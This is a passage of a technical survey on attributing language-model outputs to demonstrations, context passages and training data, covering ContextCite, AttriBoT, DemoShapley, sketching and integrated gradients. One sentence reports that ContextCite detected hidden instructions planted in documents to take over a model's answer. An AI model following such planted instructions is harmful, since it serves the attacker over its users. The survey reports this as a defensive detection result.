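| Questions about a document | 0.21, 0.13 | 0.17, 0.26 | 0.86, 0.88 |
| Pretraining text | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.63 |

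Gradients predicted the effect of a real training step on every kind of text, as the high values in the last column show. The middle column shows that putting an example in the prompt resembled training on it only when the example and the test were the same kind of task. Within a task, agreement also weakened as the content of the examples and the test became less similar. When the tasks differed, the argument failed, and more similar content did not restore agreement.

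Even the agreement on Alpaca may mean less than it seems. Each score combines results from 100 test instructions, so the two methods could agree on which examples are generally clear and well written but not on which ones help with a particular question. Gradients also depend heavily on the format of an answer, and the Alpaca examples have the same format as the test instructions.

### Does either score select better training data?

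Jiao and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia-1B on data chosen by each method. They sorted the Alpaca examples into overlapping groups by prompt score, formed groups of the same sizes from the gradient ranking, and trained on 700 random examples from each group. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the fine-tuned models' answers to 805 instructions with the original model's answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the fine-tuned model.

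| Prompt score of the group | Chosen by prompting | Chosen by gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or lower | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Above 0.5 | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| Above 0.8 | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| Above 0.85 | 62.3% | 63.0% |
| Above 0.9 | 51.8% | 56.0% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that the two methods select data of similar quality, but similar results are weak evidence of agreement if neither method clearly beats random selection. About 92% of the dataset scored above 0.5, so drawing from that group is almost the same as choosing at random. The stricter groups did at most two points better, which could be chance with 805 instructions.

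The examples with the highest prompt scores were also worse training data than those with the lowest. The highest-scoring group had the lowest win rate in the 2024 experiment too, but it contained only 792 examples, while other groups had thousands. The published version used 700 training examples from each group, so the amount of data cannot explain the result. An example that helps with nearly every question when placed in a prompt may mainly show what an answer looks like, and a model may learn little from training on hundreds of such examples.

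Prompting does save computation. Scoring all of Alpaca took 10 hours of GPU time, compared with 90 for gradients.

### When the model already knows the answer

In *Fast Training Dataset Attribution via In-Context Learning*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) use prompts to estimate how much whole datasets contributed to a model's answers. They assume that if a model has already learned from a dataset, adding text from it to the prompt will hardly change the answer. They therefore take a small change as a sign of a large contribution, whereas in-context probing would give the same text a low score.

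Both assumptions can be reasonable because they concern different effects. Suppose a model learned a fact from a single document and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98. Adding the document to the prompt might raise this to 0.99, which lowers the loss by only 0.01. Without training on the document, the probability might have been 0.30, and the loss would have been 1.18 higher than it is now. A further training step on the document would also change little, so in-context probing can agree with gradients from the finished model and still miss how much the document originally contributed.

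Fotouhi and colleagues tested two methods on questions with yes-or-no answers. For each question, a search tool retrieves relevant passages from a dataset and adds them to the prompt. The first method measures how similar the answer stays as datasets are added, averaged over combinations of the other datasets. The second treats the model as a weighted mixture of a general model and one specialist per dataset:

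p(answer) = π₀p₀ + π₁p₁ + … + πₖpₖ

Each weight π is a dataset's contribution. When the prompt contains passages from dataset *j*, the method assumes that specialist *j* receives the weight of all the other specialists, so the probability becomes π₀p₀ + (1 − π₀)pⱼ. Only the total probabilities on the left-hand sides are known, and many combinations of weights and specialists would fit them. The method therefore adds penalties that favour equal contributions and specialists that spread probability evenly over the possible outputs. Its results depend partly on these penalties.

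For BoolQ, a public set of questions that was probably in the models' training data, the mixture method estimated the training data's contribution at about 0.6 for four models, including GPT-4. For questions about the 2024 Olympics, which took place after the models were trained, it estimated 0.10 to 0.16. But it estimated 0.38 to 0.46 for an altered version of BoolQ that could not have been in any model's training data. TRAK, which uses gradients, made a similar mistake, with estimates of 0.35 and 0.39 for the two models tested. Both methods seem to have treated resemblance to the training data as a contribution from it.

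Another problem is the prompt's instruction to answer "I don't know" if the passages are insufficient. Because of that instruction alone, an unrelated passage about chemistry could change the answer, whether or not the model had trained on the passage. Fine-tuning the models on the Olympics questions provides better evidence. The estimated contribution rose steadily as Fotouhi and colleagues increased the amount of training, so the methods can detect additional training on a dataset even if the absolute values are unreliable.

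### One example or many

Jiao and colleagues also compared the two kinds of influence in a small transformer trained on linear regression, where they could control the task exactly. Each task is defined by the hidden coefficients that produce its answers. For single demonstrations, prompt scores and gradient scores agreed well when the demonstration and the query had the same coefficients and similar inputs. They agreed poorly when the coefficients differed, although very similar inputs could partly make up for this.

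The agreement broke down as prompts grew to as many as 40 demonstrations. Jiao and colleagues suggest that examples may rank differently as a group than individually. In-context probing tests each example on its own, so near copies can all score highly, even if removing one from a prompt that contains them all would change nothing.

An example's influence in training also depends on what the other examples teach, but those examples come from the training set instead of the prompt. The second review in the film-review prompt mattered because it was the only positive one. In a training set with thousands of positive reviews, the same review would have almost no influence.

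## What can be measured directly when the weights do not change?

Nguyen and Wong point out that "training" a frozen model on a set of demonstrations only means prompting with them. We can therefore measure the effect of a demonstration by deleting it and running the model again, without gradients or a theory of what happens inside the model. This can take many runs, but several methods reduce the number. Most of them are designed for context attribution in general, which scores parts of the prompt by how much each contributed to the output. A part can be a demonstration, or a sentence or paragraph from a document given to the model along with a question.

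### Averaging over random prompts

Nguyen and Wong wanted to choose demonstrations from a pool of 400 labelled examples, far more than would fit in one prompt. They drew many random sets of *k* examples, prompted the model with each set S, and measured its accuracy f(S) on 200 validation questions. The score of example *j* is

(average f(S) over the sets that contain *j*) − (average f(S) over the sets that do not)

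Each of the 400 examples in the pool appeared in at least 30 prompts on average. With 20 examples per prompt, that takes 30 × 400 / 20 = 600 prompts. The model answers 200 questions with each prompt, so it makes 120,000 predictions in total. This is a lot of computation for a large model, but it scores the whole pool, and using the chosen examples later takes no further work.

Nguyen and Wong also fitted a linear model to the same runs to predict accuracy from which examples were in the prompt. The two approaches were almost equally good at choosing helpful examples. Across all their models and tasks, their average ranks among seven selection methods were 2.96 and 2.98, compared with 4.37 for random choice (1 is best). The benefit was uneven. For OPT-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, choosing by score instead of at random raised accuracy from 29.6% to 33.3% on one multiple-choice task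 but lowered it from 54.8% to 52.5% on a test of word meanings.

These scores are averages over random sets, so they do not measure what an example did in one particular prompt. Measuring that requires deleting the example from that prompt.

### Shortcuts for leave-one-out

Leave-one-out takes *n* + 1 runs for a context with *n* parts. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines four ways of saving computation. Its scores measure how much the log probability of the model's response falls when a part is removed.

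Deleting part of the context does not change the activations that a left-to-right language model computes for the text before it, so software can cache and reuse them. This covers half the context on average, which in theory makes the calculation twice as fast. In practice it was 1.6 times as fast. The scores stay the same apart from rounding.

Grouping tests large parts first, then the smaller parts inside the important ones. Suppose a document has 10 paragraphs of 10 sentences each. The method deletes each paragraph in turn, keeps the two with the largest effects, joins them into a shorter context, and deletes each of their 20 sentences in turn. The model processes about 1,280 sentences in total, compared with 9,900 for deleting all 100 sentences one at a time from the full document. This works if a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. On questions about Wikipedia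 articles, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

A third way to reduce computation is to score the deletions with a smaller model from the same family, called a proxy. The large model writes the response, and the proxy measures how much less probable that response becomes after each deletion. Scores from a Llama model with 70 billion weights had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-weight model and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-weight model. The proxy can also select a few sentences so that the large model scores only those. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-weight model scored highest included 85% of the sentences with unusually large effects on the 70-billion-weight model.

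Together, the shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times as fast. Their scores still matched the large model's true leave-one-out scores better than attention weights, text similarity or the size of input gradients did. But only caching preserves the exact scores. Grouping and pruning both compute their final scores in a shortened context, where a sentence can look more important because other sentences with the same information have been removed. Liu and colleagues tested the shortcuts on questions about documents, not on demonstrations. A small model might learn less from demonstrations than a large one does, so the proxy's high correlations may not hold for demonstrations.

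### Deleting half the context at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many parts at once. Each run keeps every part with probability one half, independently of the others, and records the probability p of the original response. The method then fits a linear model that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) from a list v of ones and zeros, which marks the parts that were present. It chooses the weights w and a constant b to minimise

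the sum over runs of (log(p / (1 − p)) − b − w · v)² + λ × the sum of |wᵢ|

The weight wᵢ is the score of part *i*. The last term is a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero.

This sparsity reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the method used 32 runs, while leave-one-out would have needed 99. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and deleting both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of deleting each one. When only *k* of *n* parts matter and their effects add up, the number of runs needed is, by a known theorem, on the order of *k* log *n*, so squaring the number of parts only doubles the number of runs. The guarantee does not hold if the effects do not add up, but a user can test this by checking whether the linear model predicts the results of a few runs that were not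 used to fit it.

With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention, input gradients and text similarity at predicting how deletions affect question answering and summaries. In Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, ContextCite's linear datamodeling scores for Llama 3 8B were 0.87 to 0.97 on three datasets, and AttriBoT's were 0.76 to 0.88. That measure favours ContextCite because it tests predictions about random deletions, which ContextCite is fitted to predict.

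The same runs can explain every sentence of a response, since only the recorded probabilities differ from sentence to sentence. They can also expose tampering. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to take over the model's answer, the hidden instruction was the highest-scoring part more than 95% of the time.

Deleting text can cause errors in any method that uses it. If a sentence about one man is deleted, "he" in the next sentence may refer to someone else. Earlier parts of a response can also hide an effect. If the model writes that a person was born in 1990 and then gives the person's age, the age follows from the model's own previous sentence, so deleting the source of the birth year may hardly affect the age.

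### Two copies of one demonstration

Suppose a prompt contains two copies of the same positive film review as demonstrations, and the correct answer to the query is "positive". The model gives this answer a probability of 0.5 without demonstrations and 0.9 with one or both copies. Deleting either copy leaves the probability at 0.9, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero, although the two together raise the probability by 0.4.

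Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide that 0.4 between them. The method adds the demonstrations one at a time, records how much each one helps when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders:

| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In general, if V(S) is the model's performance with the set of demonstrations S, the Shapley value of demonstration *i* among *n* is

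φᵢ = (1/n) × the sum over all S without *i* of [V(S with *i*) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S that leave out *i*. The values of all the demonstrations add up to the total gain from the full prompt.

Other methods divide the credit differently. With two copies, an unpenalized linear fit to probabilities under random deletions also gives each copy 0.2. With five copies, it gives each only 0.025, because a random deletion removes all four other copies only one time in 16. Each copy's Shapley value would be 0.08. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail when many parts contain the same information. Nguyen and Wong's score would instead give each of two copies nearly the full 0.4, because two copies in a pool of 400 rarely land in the same prompt of 20. A user who picks the highest scores might then pick both.

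When a prompt contains several copies of a demonstration, a leave-one-out score of zero correctly indicates that the output does not depend on that particular copy. The score becomes misleading when someone deletes every demonstration that scored zero, because the output may still depend on keeping at least one copy.

### Shapley values for demonstrations

An exact Shapley value requires the model's performance on every subset. For 20 demonstrations there are 2²⁰, or about a million, and more if the order matters. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *DemoShapley*, estimate the values by sampling:

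1. Pick K demonstrations at random from the pool and put them in random order.
2. Measure performance on a set of development questions with no demonstrations.
3. Add the demonstrations one at a time, measuring performance after each.
4. If the change exceeds a threshold, use it to update that demonstration's running average.
5. Repeat until the averages settle or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

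Each round takes K runs per development question, and the measurement without demonstrations can be reused in every round. The averages approach the quantity they estimate as the number of samples grows, but no set number of rounds guarantees a given accuracy. The random orders also average out the effect of position, so the result does not describe the order a user chose.

Xie and colleagues also propose a version that gives more weight to gains in short prompts, where one more demonstration tends to matter most. They tested this version and ordinary Shapley values on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by choosing 16 film reviews to help it classify financial news. Accuracy was 66.3% with the weighted version and 65.2% with ordinary Shapley values, compared with 62.2% for Nguyen and Wong's score, 59.4% for leave-one-out and 53.2% for random choice. On an altered set of yes-or-no questions,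 the weighted version reached 57.4% and the ordinary one 56.8%, hardly better than the 56.2% for random choice.

### Estimating every deletion together

A method from November 2026 uses a number of runs that does not grow with the length of the prompt. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give each token a number wᵢ, where 0 means the token is fully present and 1 means it is deleted. Values in between partly hide the token from the model's attention. Write φ(w) for the measured output, such as the log probability of the response, and eᵢ for the setting that deletes only token *i*. A Taylor expansion around the full prompt gives

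φ(eᵢ) = φ(0) + ∂φ/∂wᵢ + second-order term + higher-order terms

One gradient computation gives ∂φ/∂wᵢ for every token. The second-order terms are the diagonal entries of a matrix with a row and a column for each token, which would be too large to compute for a long prompt. But software can multiply this matrix by a vector without building it, as with the Hessian of the training loss, and can estimate the diagonal from products with random vectors.

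For example, if a matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), multiplying it by the signs (1, 1) gives (4, 3), and multiplying each entry by its sign again changes nothing. The signs (1, −1) give (2, −1), which becomes (2, 1) after the second multiplication. The average of (4, 3) and (2, 1) is (3, 2), the diagonal of the matrix. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead of signs because these also work for the higher-order terms. They discard extreme estimates before averaging. For the tokens whose estimates look noisiest, they run the model with each one deleted in turn and use the exact result.

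The method needs on the order of √(log(1/ε)) / ε evaluations, or *n* if that is smaller, to estimate all the effects with an error proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, that is about 215 times an unspecified constant, whether the prompt has ten thousand tokens or a million. Liaw and colleagues prove that the estimates are this accurate with 99% probability, and that no algorithm with the same kind of access can match this with fewer evaluations, except by a constant factor.

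The proof assumes that the model is stable, meaning that the terms of the Taylor expansion shrink quickly enough. There is no agreed way to partially delete a token, and some ways do not make the model stable. On a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B, Liaw and colleagues found that the terms shrank as expected and the estimates were accurate, but larger models may behave differently. The method requires access to the weights, and each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run because it carries higher derivatives through the gradient calculation. Like AttriBoT, it estimates leave-one-out effects, so two copies would still each score zero.

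| Method | What it estimates | Cost for n parts | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The effect of deleting one part | n + 1 runs, or about half that computation with caching | Exact |
| AttriBoT with grouping or a proxy | The same, approximately | Fewer or smaller runs, over 300 times faster in combination | None |
| Nguyen and Wong's score | An example's average effect in random prompts of k | About 30n/k prompts, each with every validation question | Improves with more prompts |
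| ContextCite | The average effect under random deletion | 32 runs in the main tests | Order of k log n runs, if k parts matter and their effects add up |
| DemoShapley | The average gain over sets and orders | K runs per sampled order and question | Improves with more samples |
| Sketching | The effect of deleting one part | Order of √(log(1/ε)) / ε evaluations, at most order n | Error proportional to ε with 99% probability, if the model is stable |

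### Gradients with respect to the input

Gradients can still be used with a frozen model if they are taken with respect to the input. Zhang and colleagues use such gradients to choose demonstrations, and the derivative ∂φ/∂wᵢ in the sketching method is another example.

The simplest method scores each part of the prompt by the size of the gradient of the response's probability with respect to that part's embeddings. It needs only one gradient computation, but ContextCite and AttriBoT both outperformed it.

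A gradient at the full prompt also misses the effect of duplicated examples. Let a and b, between 0 and 1, be how strongly the two copies of the film review are present, and suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.5 + 0.4(a + b − ab). This matches the earlier example, with 0.5 for no copies and 0.9 for one or two. The derivative with respect to a is 0.4(1 − b), which is zero when the other copy is fully present (b = 1), and the same holds for b with the roles reversed.

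Integrated gradients avoid this by following a path from a reference input x′, such as blank padding, to the real input x. The score of entry *i* is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

If both copies start at 0 and grow together, the derivative falls steadily from 0.4 to 0, so each copy gets the average, 0.2, which is also its Shapley value here. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), in this case 0.4. A demonstration's score is the sum of the scores of all its entries.

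Researchers disagree on how well this works for demonstrations. *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, a 2025 workshop paper by Datta, Wang and colleagues, reports that the scores reliably capture the influence of individual examples on a model's predictions. Later examples in the prompt generally scored higher, which matches findings from gradient-free methods. The paper also discusses which prompt formats suit the method best, so its accuracy may depend on the format.

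In *DETAIL*, by contrast, integrated gradients did no better than chance at identifying the least helpful demonstrations. This held for the two tasks mentioned earlier and for two others. On Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, accuracy was 44.2% after removing the lowest-scoring demonstrations and 45.7% after removing random ones. On AG News, the figures were 35.1% and 37.9%.

Benihaddadene and colleagues compared the scores with actual leave-one-out effects in TabDPT, one of their tabular models. The rank correlation averaged only 0.20 over 38 datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.35.

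These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests differ. *DETAIL* measured accuracy on new questions, so it tested whether the scores help to choose demonstrations, not whether they explain a given answer. The TabDPT result tests explanation more directly, but it depends on the reference input. Benihaddadene and colleagues replaced the demonstration under study with padding and left the others in place. If the total score were computed precisely, it would equal the change in the prediction from this replacement. A low correlation with the effect of deletion may mean that the model treats padding differently from a missing row, or that the path had too few steps.

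Integrated gradients may therefore be accurate for some models, prompt formats and reference inputs, but a user can only find out by comparing them with real deletions. For a prompt with ten demonstrations, the complete comparison takes 11 runs and makes the gradients unnecessary.

### When the prompt repeats what the model knows

Even an exact leave-one-out score can mislead someone who wants to know which passages support an answer. Adding or removing a passage changes little if the model has already learned what it contains, an assumption on which Fotouhi and colleagues base their method. Such a passage scores low even if it supports the answer.

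Trinh and colleagues tested this by controlling what a model had learned. They collected 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and gave each one a context of six passages. Three came from documents they later used to fine-tune the model, and three from documents they held out. They chose all six for relevance to the question and shuffled them. They then scored the passages on the original model and again on the fine-tuned one.

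They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM searches long contexts using scores similar to leave-one-out, and TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar hidden states. The table shows how well each method's two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the rankings were identical, and the top places count most.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
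|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.32 on this scale, so most of these figures are only slightly better than chance. Some of the disagreement may come from other effects of fine-tuning, or from small differences between scores, which can easily reorder six passages. Fine-tuning on unrelated text would show how much change to expect without the new knowledge. But as predicted, the scores fell after fine-tuning for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all measure changes in the response's probability. They hardly changed for TokenShapley, which uses hidden states.

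The passages also overlapped. For Qwen3-32B, AttriBoT's top passage alone provided 56% of the accuracy gained from the full context, but removing it from the full context lost only 7% of that gain. The other five passages could mostly replace it, as one copy of the film review could replace the other.

Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should give a supporting passage the same score whether or not the model already knows its content. This is reasonable if the score is meant to identify evidence, but a counterfactual score should fall when the model stops depending on the passage. The same applies to demonstrations of a task the model can already do.

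A low score therefore has at least three possible causes: the passage is irrelevant, another passage repeats it, or the model already knows what it contains. Trinh and colleagues adapted the four methods to predict which passages came from the fine-tuning documents, in some cases by comparing the scores with the model's answer when it had no context. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.
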